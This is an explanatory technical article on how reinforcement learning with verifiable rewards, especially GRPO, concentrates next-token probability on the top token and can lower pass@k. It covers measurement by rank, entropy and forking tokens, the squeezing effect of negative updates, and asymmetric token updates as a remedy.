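# How reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the most likely token, why this can lower pass@k, and asymmetric token updates as a remedy

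## Background: training on checkable answers, and the difference between one attempt and many

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming problems with unit tests. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and the training step makes right answers more likely. The method was central to the reasoning models that appeared from 2024 on, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It usually raises the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. In several experiments, however, the share solved at least once in a hundred attempts barely changed, and in some it fell below that of the model before RLVR training.

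### How a model writes a response

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary. Any of these items could come next, so each is a candidate, and a modern vocabulary holds more than 100,000 of them. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

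p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

Here z(v) is the logit of candidate v, the sum runs over every candidate u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one candidate, called the sampled token, at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats, with the model computing a new distribution for each position, until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one improbable token is enough to make a line of reasoning rare.

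Temperature controls how random the draw is. Values below 1 shift probability toward the leading candidates, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-1 token, the candidate with the highest probability, so the same prompt gives the same output each time (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026). A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely candidates. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed it because tens of thousands of improbable candidates together come up often enough to spoil a text. Under top-p the software keeps the smallest set of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

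Suppose three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.6, they become 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then removes the least likely token, because the other two already cover 0.97, and rescales their probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16. Temperature and top-p leave the model unchanged, whereas RLVR changes the weights that produce the logits, and so changes the distribution to which these settings are applied.

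### One round of training

The RLVR algorithm that matters most here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each response against the prediction. GRPO drops that network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, and judges each response against other responses to the same question. One round goes like this:

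1. The current model writes a group of G responses to a question, often 8 or 16. The software records the probability that the model gave to each token at the moment of drawing it.
2. A verifier checks each response and gives it a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation). A positive advantage means that training will reinforce the response's tokens, and a negative one that it will penalise them.
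4. For each token the algorithm forms a ratio γ: the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by the recorded probability. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change.
5. The algorithm clips the ratio to a band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically around 0.2, and takes the smaller of γ·A and clipped γ·A as the token's contribution.
6. It averages these contributions over the tokens of each response and over the group, often subtracts a penalty for straying from a frozen reference model, and adjusts the weights to raise the total. The adjusted model writes the next group.

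GRPO weights a rare success more heavily than a common one. For example, if a group of four responses earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first response earns a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

Every token in a response has the same advantage, so training penalizes the sound steps in a wrong answer along with the error that made it wrong, and reinforces unnecessary steps in a correct answer.

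The clip limits how far a single round can push a token's probability. Suppose that a token in a correct response had a recorded probability of 0.40. Raising it increases the objective only up to 0.48. Beyond that, γ exceeds 1.2, so the token's contribution stays constant and its gradient is zero. If the response were incorrect, the downward push would stop at 0.32. But each round starts from newly recorded probabilities, so a mild preference can still grow into a near-certainty over hundreds of rounds.

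When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the mean equals each reward, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient apart from the reference penalty. This happens on problems the model always solves and on those it never solves.

### Counting success over many attempts

The standard measure of many-attempt success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. Researchers report its average over the problems in a benchmark. If a single response is correct with probability p and the attempts are independent, then, as Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, write it:

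pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For any one problem, pass@k depends only on p and k. A model whose correct responses are nearly identical scores as well as one whose correct responses vary, if p is the same. Variety matters because it affects how many problems keep a p usefully above zero.

Nobody observes p directly, so it has to come from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

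pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses, chosen from the n, that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 56 all-wrong sets among 252, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. Sampling error in the success rate does not cancel out once it passes through a k-th power, and on average the result comes out too low.

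The sampling temperature also affects the score. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If one model's distribution is sharper than another's, comparing them at the same temperature can give one an unfair advantage at large k.

### How one number rises while the other falls

Imagine a benchmark of two problems, with invented success rates before and after training:

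| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier problem | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Success rate, harder problem | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@64 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Before training, 64 attempts almost always solve the easier problem and solve the harder one 96 percent of the time. After training, 64 attempts still almost always solve the easier problem, but they solve the harder one only about 6 percent of the time. The harder problem's single-attempt success rate fell by just five percentage points, which has little effect on pass@1 compared with the sixty-point gain on the easier problem. The pass@k curves for before and after training cross between four and five attempts.

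The reward in RLVR scores one response at a time, so training maximises pass@1 on the training problems, and by that measure the trade in the table is excellent. Shah and colleagues give a simpler case. A model that considers Yes 70 percent likely and No 30 percent likely could answer in those proportions, but GRPO would drive it toward answering Yes every time, because that is right most often on a single attempt. Once the model always answers Yes, extra attempts don't help when the right answer is No.

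### The finding of 2025

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) turned this possibility into an active research question. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. Both versions of each model were sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a training run conducted for the paper, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while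 pass@256 steadily declined.

Success rates across problems followed much the same pattern as in the two-problem table. After training, more problems had success rates near 1 and fewer had rates around 0.1 or 0.2, but more had a rate of exactly 0.

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which would favour a base model that scatters its guesses. To check for this, the researchers read the responses to the hardest GSM8K problems (a set of school-level word problems) that each model had managed to solve. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. The check is small, but it makes lucky guessing an unlikely source of the gap. The same pattern in programming, where unit tests are very hard to pass by chance, makes it less likely still. The researchers also raised the trained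 model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a loss of overall randomness explains only part of the gap.

Yue and colleagues received a Best Paper Runner-up Award for the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They concluded more broadly that the RLVR methods of the day taught no new reasoning and only made the base model's existing abilities easier to reach. The crossing curves alone do not support so strong a claim, and it applies to the models and training runs of early 2025. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) showed that RLVR can lower or raise pass@k at large k, depending on the order of the training stages. When reinforcement learning began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, without first training the model to imitate worked solutions, both pass@1 and pass@32 went up.

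In a small replication with a newer model, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 training steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and the scores from pass@4 to pass@16 rose by nearly 5, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19, and could easily be chance. The ten problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts remained unsolved after training, which is somewhat stronger evidence, though ten problems is also a small sample. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of the result.

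### Why the hundredth attempt matters

A user who sees a single answer cares about pass@1. Many attempts help when something can identify a correct one, as unit tests do for code and a proof checker does for formal mathematics. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, an early code-writing model, on a set of programming problems. It solved 37.7 percent with one sample per problem, and 77.5 percent with 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to choose among them. When the researchers chose among the samples without the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on what repeated sampling can achieve, and how close a system comes to it depends on the checker.

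Many-attempt success also affects training. GRPO learns from a hard problem only when at least one response in the group is correct, and the chance of that is pass@k with k equal to the group size. For the harder problem in the table, a group of eight contains a correct response about 34 percent of the time before training and less than 1 percent of the time afterwards. At that rate, the problem almost never produces a gradient that could raise its success rate again. Groups with no correct response are common in practice. Verma describes a run on hard competition mathematics in which 70 percent of the steps had zero reward and zero loss because every response was wrong. Researchers describe the problem as a failure of exploration because a model that stops sampling unusual solutions also stops receiving reinforcement for them.

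*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren et al., 2025) attributes the drop in pass@k to training that concentrates probability on the top-1 token at individual positions in the text, until repeated attempts follow the same path. Its remedy, first named SimKO and later CaSP, spreads the reward across several of the most likely tokens in correct responses and penalises the top-1 token more heavily in incorrect ones.

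## What concentration on the top token is, and how it is measured

Concentration is the movement of next-token probability onto the most likely (top-1) token during training. If training raises the top-1 token's probability from 0.70 to 0.99, the combined probability of all other tokens at that position falls from 0.30 to 0.01. The effect compounds over a whole response. Suppose a solution has 20 positions where the reasoning could go more than one way. If the top-1 token has a probability of 0.70 at each position, fewer than one attempt in a thousand picks it at all 20. At 0.99, 82 percent of attempts do, so most sampled solutions follow the same line of reasoning.

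Storing every candidate's probability at every position is impractical, so researchers summarise the distributions, and different summaries can disagree about the same model.

### Following the ranks

Peng and colleagues sort the candidates at each position by probability and follow each rank separately. For rank n they compute

Λ⁽ⁿ⁾ = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₗ log p(rank-n candidate at position l of response i)

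where G is the number of responses and |yᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens. This is the average log-probability of the rank-n candidate over all the positions the model generated, with short and long responses counting equally. A log-probability is 0 for a certain token and falls as the token gets rarer: about −0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 for 0.01. The ranking starts afresh at each position, so rank 1 is whatever token leads there. Peng and colleagues follow ranks 1 to 3, because the leading few candidates hold nearly all the probability.

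A companion measure, written Λ without a rank, is the same average for the token the model actually drew. It can never exceed Λ⁽¹⁾, since no candidate is more probable than the top-1 token. When both curves are near zero, the model draws its top-1 token almost every time, so repeated attempts have little room to differ. Both values must be near zero to show this, because the curves would also coincide, at −0.69, if every position offered two equally likely candidates.

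### What happened under GRPO

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH. Under GRPO, the rank-1 curve rose toward a probability of 1 and approached the sampled-token curve, while the curves for ranks 2 and 3 fell. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern. Training on correct responses alone made the concentration much worse than under GRPO, and training on incorrect responses alone made it milder. The update rule explains these differences.

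The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper give different figures for how far ranks 2 and 3 sank in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the 2025 version, their probabilities fall to 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, while in the 2026 version their log-probabilities fall below −8 and −10. The paper's pseudo-code converts log-probabilities to probabilities with the exponential function, so these are natural logarithms, and −8 and −10 correspond to probabilities of about 3 in 10,000 and 5 in 100,000. The 2026 figures are very probably right, and the 2025 figures look like the same values mistaken for powers of ten. For rank 2, the two versions differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

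Even the corrected figures are easy to misread. Exponentiating an average log-probability gives a geometric mean, which very small values pull down. The rank-2 token has a very small probability at most positions because most are routine, such as the rest of a word, a bracket, or the next digit of a number already in the text. Suppose its probability is 0.00001 at 80 percent of positions and 0.2 at the other 20 percent. The average log-probability is −9.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 7 in 100,000, even though the rank-2 token is still sampled a fifth of the time at one position in five.

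Changes at the routine positions alone can also move the curve. In the same example, a tenfold drop in the runner-up's probability at the routine positions lowers the average by 1.8, while the same drop at the open positions lowers it by less than 0.5, even though it would narrow the range of solutions far more. The falling curves therefore show that alternatives became less likely on average, but not where in the response this happened. The positions also change along with the probabilities, because each point on a curve comes from text the model wrote at that stage of training.

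Peng and colleagues avoided the averaging by using histograms that sort positions by the probability of the candidate at each rank. In the GRPO-trained model, the top-1 token fell in the highest probability bin at over 90 percent of positions. The base model's top-1 tokens also clustered in that bin, though less heavily, which fits the idea that most positions were routine before GRPO training. At rank 6, over 95 percent of candidates had a probability below 0.05 in every model tested, which supports tracking only the top few candidates.

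The 2026 version adds figures showing individual token positions. For two stretches of 20 tokens, Peng and colleagues listed candidates from the most probable downward until they covered 95 percent of the probability. The base model kept a small set of alternatives to the sampled tokens. After GRPO, many positions needed only one candidate to reach 95 percent. Top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting, uses the same cutoff, so it would choose the same token at those positions on every attempt. Two short excerpts can't show how common such positions are, but unlike the averages, they show specific places in a solution where the narrowing occurs.

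### Low entropy is a different thing

Researchers more often track entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one token is certain and grows as probability spreads over more candidates. At temperature 1, the expected log-probability of a sampled token is exactly −H, so the sampled-token curve of Peng and colleagues is in effect the negative of an entropy curve. Their curves for separate ranks also show how much probability each rank holds, which entropy alone does not.

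Peng and colleagues illustrate the gap with two distributions of identical entropy. The arithmetic is easy to follow with an even pair of candidates and a lopsided set of seven:

| | Even pair | Lopsided seven |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.85, then six at 0.025 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log-probability of rank 1 | −0.69 | −0.16 |
| Log-probability of rank 2 | −0.69 | −3.69 |
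| Chance that ten attempts never draw the rank-2 token | 0.1% | 78% |
| Candidates needed to cover 95% | 2 | 5 |

With two equally likely tokens, ten attempts will almost certainly try both. In the lopsided distribution, most attempts choose the same token, and any particular alternative is likely to go untried. Entropy doesn't capture this difference, because it is the same for both distributions. Counting the tokens needed to reach 95 percent of the probability is misleading, because it makes the lopsided distribution look broader.

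*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that a position with one clear leader and a long, flat tail has high entropy even though the next token is hardly in doubt. If the 0.15 outside the top token were spread over 150 tokens at 0.001 each, entropy would rise to 1.17 nats, but the top token would still have probability 0.85. The paper instead uses the margin between the two most probable tokens, p₁ − p₂, which is 0 for the even pair and 0.825 for the lopsided seven.

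Entropy extends naturally to a whole response. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) averages it over the length of a response and takes the exponential to get a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next steps. Both distributions in the table have a branching factor of 2. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.1 allows roughly 14,000 effectively different texts, while a factor of 1.01 allows fewer than three. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that develops the same work, describes a sharp concentration of probability early in the response after alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. "Instruct" models such as Llama3.2-3B-Instruct have had this kind of training, so some of their concentration may predate RLVR.

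A model can also vary its wording across responses and still reach the same answer each time. For this reason, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) drew 32 responses to each mathematics question and computed two entropies, one averaged over tokens and one over the distinct final answers. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites this work as showing that the two can diverge under RLVR.

### Rare, or gone

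Concentration makes alternatives to the top token rarer. Loss of support is a stronger condition, in which an alternative has become too rare ever to be drawn. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice whether an alternative has lost support depends on the number of samples and on whether top-p sampling discards it before the draw.

The two readings of the rank-2 figure imply very different chances of sampling an alternative token. If the alternative had a probability of 3 in 10,000 at some position, the chance of drawing it there at least once in 256 attempts would be about 8 percent. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, the chance would be about 3 in a million. Repeated sampling would therefore sometimes find the alternative under the first reading, even though the distribution is heavily concentrated, while the second amounts to a loss of support for any realistic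 sampling budget.

*The Invisible Leash* reports a net loss of support over whole solutions after RLVR. Training made it easier to sample solutions the base model could already find, and it added new ones on some tasks, but the model lost more solutions than it gained. Some gains that appeared partway through also disappeared as training continued.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RLVR-trained versions on the same text, written by the trained model. One version came from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further in each round and drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The other, SimpleRL, came from a more tightly constrained GRPO run. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 percent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 percent under SimpleRL.

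At the positions that changed substantially, the trained model's top-1 token had been the base model's top-1 token only about 30 percent of the time. It had been among the base model's top three in over 80 percent of cases under DAPO and over 90 percent under SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of the new top-1 tokens under DAPO had started with a probability below 0.01, and almost none had under SimpleRL. So RLVR can concentrate probability on a token that the base model ranked second or third, and "concentration on the top-1 token" does not always mean concentration on the base model's first choice. The comparison does not show how unlikely the other candidates became.

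### Forking tokens

If most positions are routine, the ones worth watching are those where the reasoning can branch. These are usually identified by their high entropy, a method from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured entropy at more than a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Just over half the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20 percent exceeded 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy were connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "because", along with "suppose" and "assume", which open a line of argument. Those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens forking tokens. Both distributions in the table above are slightly over the 0.672 threshold,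 so they would count as forking tokens.

One experiment tested whether forking tokens matter by sampling them at one temperature and all other tokens at another. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens hurt accuracy far more than lowering it for the other tokens. Raising it for the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it for forking tokens gave much better results.

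They then trained models with DAPO in two ways, once with updates from every token and once with updates from only the 20 percent with the highest entropy. Compared with updating every token, updating only the high-entropy tokens raised Qwen3-32B's average single-attempt accuracy from 55.8 to 63.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 45.6 to 56.7 percent on AIME 2025. Qwen3-14B gained about 5 points on each. Qwen3-8B's average over six benchmarks rose only from 53.7 to 54.2 percent. Training on only the other 80 percent of tokens made performance much worse. After 1,360 training steps on Qwen3-14B, 87 percent of the high-entropy positions were the same as in the base model.

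They also found that positions with higher initial entropy tended to gain more entropy during training in this run, which does not fit easily with a simple account of concentration. The most likely reason is DAPO's looser upper limit on how far a token's probability can rise per round. Meng and colleagues compared two DAPO versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with that limit at 28 percent and one at the usual 20. The version with the tighter limit ended with lower entropy and more of its probability on one or two dominant tokens. The concentration that Peng and colleagues measured is thus a tendency of GRPO under common settings, and other RLVR recipes can weaken or reverse it.

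### Does entropy pick out the right tokens?

There is good evidence that a small number of tokens strongly affects accuracy. Meng and colleagues generated solutions with the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, but took the next token from the SimpleRL version wherever the two models' distributions differed strongly. Changing fewer than 4 percent of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 percent to over 25 percent, the level of the trained model. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8 percent. But they found these tokens by comparing the models before and after training, so the method can't identify them in advance. Entropy can be measured at every step, but researchers disagree about how well it indicates which tokens matter.

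Verma's results support selecting tokens by entropy. In a small probe of 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems, Verma found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much training changed its distribution. The 10 percent of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70 percent of the total change. Meng and colleagues agree that the positions training does not change are mostly low-entropy ones. But among the positions that DAPO changed, they found many where the base model had been confident, and selecting by entropy would miss those.

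Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, argue that entropy has to be read together with the probability of the token actually drawn. They propose the Relative Surprisal Index:

RSI = 1 + log p(sampled token) / H

The index has an expected value of 0 at any position. It approaches 1 for a token that was nearly certain and is negative for one that was less likely than usual for its position. In the table's even pair, either token scores 0. In the lopsided case, the leader scores about 0.76 and each of the others about −4.3, so the index distinguishes two distributions with the same entropy. The training method based on it discards tokens with very high scores because they are too predictable and tokens with very low scores because they are too erratic.

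Lv and colleagues also tried the top-20-percent rule of Wang and colleagues, this time with GRPO and smaller models. The figures are average single-attempt accuracy, in percent, on AIME and AMC, another competition:

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Selected by RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 14.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 21.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 31.24 |

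Selecting by entropy did slightly worse than using every token on the two smaller models and slightly better on the largest. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who saw real gains only at 14 billion parameters and above. RSI's advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because each model size had its own cut-off for predictable tokens. With the cut-off that worked best for the 3-billion model, the 7-billion model beat plain GRPO by only 0.08 points. The stronger evidence for RSI is that it identified a larger share of the tokens that training had changed strongly, at all three sizes. None of these experiments measured pass@k, so "tokens that matter" refers only to getting a single answer right.

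A high-entropy token may also reflect only a choice of wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labelled tokens by function and found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the rest reflected a choice between phrasings. Studies that shorten reasoning by deleting text have produced conflicting results. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which removing high-entropy steps sharply reduced accuracy and another in which discarding high-entropy tokens could improve it, and finds no consensus on what entropy captures.

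Measuring entropy over units longer than a token may help. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) restarted solutions from selected points to explore other continuations. Points selected by token entropy were bunched together, and the pass rate was 12.0. Forcing them apart raised it to as much as 15.3, and selecting points by the entropy of whole sentences did better still. Peng and colleagues call entropy a coarse and incomplete measure of exploration, but they use token entropy to decide where SimKO and CaSP act.

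## How updates push probability toward the top token

The probabilities at each position add up to one, so an update that raises one token's probability must lower others. For a single position whose logits can move freely, we can calculate exactly how each probability changes with a little algebra.

### The push on each logit

At the start of a round, before the ratio γ has drifted from 1, GRPO follows the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, multiplied by its advantage. If the sampled token is y, its log-probability is

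log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u))

The first term depends only on the sampled token's own logit. The second depends on every logit, and its derivative with respect to any one of them is that candidate's probability. The push on each logit is therefore

- 1 − p(y) for the sampled token
- −p(v) for every other candidate v

Reinforcing a sampled token with probability 0.7 raises its logit by 0.3 and lowers the other logits by a total of 0.3, with more likely alternatives falling further. A negative advantage reverses the direction of these changes. A sampled token's logit changes by only 0.01 if its probability was 0.99, but by 0.99 if its probability was 0.01. These figures and those below omit the learning rate and assume an advantage of +1 or −1 unless another is given.

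### When the likelier token pulls ahead

Peng and colleagues begin their explanation of concentration by observing that a model draws likely tokens more often, so correct responses reinforce them more often. This difference in frequency does not explain concentration by itself, because the updates also differ in size. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training reinforces whichever one the model draws. In ten draws, the model picks the first candidate about nine times, and its logit rises by 0.1 each time. The one draw of the second candidate lowers the first candidate's logit by 0.9, so the net change is zero. The same cancellation holds for any number of candidates if they all have the same expected advantage.

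So a gap can only widen, on average, when some candidates do better than others. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the expected push on a candidate's logit as

p(v) × (r(v) − r̄)

where r(v) is the candidate's reward and r̄ is the average reward over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. For a token inside a longer response, r(v) is the chance that the model reaches a correct answer after choosing that token.

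Suppose there are three candidates, and only the third leads to a wrong answer:

| Candidate | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 |

The first two candidates have the same advantage, but the first gains twice as much because the formula multiplies that advantage by a larger probability. GRPO would divide all three pushes by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would leave their proportions unchanged.

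The effect builds up over training. If training follows these expected pushes in very small steps, the first candidate is about four times as likely as the second once the error rate has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, and about ten times as likely once the error rate reaches 0.1 percent. By then, the second candidate's probability has dropped from 0.30 to 0.09, even though it never led to a mistake. Reducing the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about nine times as long as reducing it from 10 percent to 1 percent, because the pushes shrink along with the error rate.

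The blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, gives a general proof that when two actions tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead as long as any worse action remains possible. The post calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. The proof assumes exact expected gradients and logits that move independently.

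Two sound lines of reasoning rarely have exactly the same chance of success, and a more probable candidate can at first extend its lead over a better one. Suppose the leading candidate has a probability of 0.6 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, a second has a probability of 0.1 and always succeeds, and a third, at 0.3, always fails. The expected pushes on their logits are +0.13, +0.04 and −0.17, so the leader gains most. The order reverses once the third candidate becomes rare enough. At probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, the leader's 80 percent success rate is below the average reward, so its logit falls and the second candidate's rises. Geodesic simulated a case with the same rewards and found that the starting probabilities determined which solution the model learned first, but enough further training always led to the better one. In this model, probability eventually concentrates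 on the best candidate even if another led at the start, though this can take a long time.

### What sampling noise adds

When two candidates are equally good and there are no bad ones, the expected push on each is zero, but individual updates can still be nonzero. GRPO makes no update if every response in a group is correct, but mistakes elsewhere in the responses leave many groups with both correct and incorrect ones. A candidate at this position then gains or loses probability depending on whether the rest of the response happened to go well.

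These random pushes favour neither candidate on average, but they can still leave one much more likely than the other. The typical random step in the gap between the two logits is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one candidate. This square root is 0.5 when the candidates are equally likely and about 0.1 when one has reached 0.99. The probabilities therefore shift more slowly once one candidate dominates, so a run can stay near one extreme for a long time.

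In twenty of Geodesic's simulations, the two best actions started out equally likely, and the policy learned from sampled responses using an algorithm equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. The runs ended with quite different splits of probability between the two actions. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate made the outcomes vary more.

Sampling noise can also favour a worse action. Mei and colleagues proved that the plain softmax gradient still converges, in probability, to the best action when it learns from samples. Natural policy gradient, which converges much faster when the gradient is exact, lacks this guarantee. It divides each reward by the probability of the sampled action, so a few early draws of a poor action can make that action very likely to be drawn and reinforced again. The method can settle permanently on any action,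 including the worst, with positive probability.

It is unclear which of the two results better describes GRPO. GRPO's clipped objective comes from PPO, which researchers often interpret as a form of natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues also assume a single best action, but the case that matters most for variety is a tie between several correct continuations.

### The squeezing effect

When a response is wrong, every sign flips. The sampled token's logit falls by 1 − p(y), and every other token's logit rises by that token's probability. A token whose logit rises can still lose probability if the top-1 token's logit rises faster.

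Take four candidates with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and suppose the model draws the third in an incorrect response. The logits move in proportion to +0.60, +0.25, −0.90 and +0.05. To first order, each probability changes by its own value times the difference between its logit's push and the probability-weighted average push, which here is 0.335. The results appear in the third row of this table, beside those for three other updates:

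| Update | First (0.60) | Second (0.25) | Third (0.10) | Fourth (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the first | +0.141 | −0.104 | −0.027 | −0.011 |
| Reinforce the third | −0.159 | +0.021 | +0.124 | +0.014 |
| Penalise the third | +0.159 | −0.021 | −0.124 | −0.014 |
| Penalise the first | −0.141 | +0.104 | +0.027 | +0.011 |

Penalising the third candidate raises the top-1 token's probability by more than the third candidate loses. The difference comes from the second and fourth candidates, which lose probability even though they were not penalised. Penalising the top-1 token lowers its probability and raises that of all three alternatives.

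Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They used it to explain a puzzle in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. During long DPO training on responses collected in advance, the probability of the preferred responses falls along with that of the rejected ones. Ren and Sutherland also tracked many related responses and found that none gained probability during the DPO phase. They argued that the missing probability had gone to whatever was already most likely under the model.

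They proved that, for a single prediction, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised label and raises that of the likeliest remaining label. They also found that likely labels usually gain and unlikely ones usually lose, and that this effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the penalised label is rare. The rarer the penalised token, the larger the share of the top-1 token's gain that comes from unpenalised candidates. In the example above, penalising the third candidate raises the top-1 token's probability by 0.159, of which 0.036 comes from unpenalised candidates. Penalising the fourth candidate instead raises it by 0.129, of which 0.062 comes from the second and third.

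Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an intuition for this. Training can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising other logits, which increases the softmax denominator. Raising the largest logit increases the denominator fastest, so gradient descent raises that logit the most.

The exact dividing line follows from the same algebra. A candidate gains from a penalty on another token only if the two tokens' probabilities together exceed the sum of squared probabilities over the vocabulary. In the example that sum is 0.435. The second and third candidates together have only 0.35, so the second loses when training penalises the third. The sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability, so a small penalty on the top-1 token raises every other candidate, whatever the shape of the distribution. (In the one exception, several candidates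 tie exactly and hold all the probability between them; they gain all the same.)

Whether an update concentrates or spreads probability depends on both its sign and the token's rank. Rewarding the top-1 token or penalising a rare token concentrates probability, while penalising the top-1 token or rewarding a rare one spreads it. In the table, for example, reinforcing the third candidate takes probability from the top-1 token and slightly raises the second and fourth.

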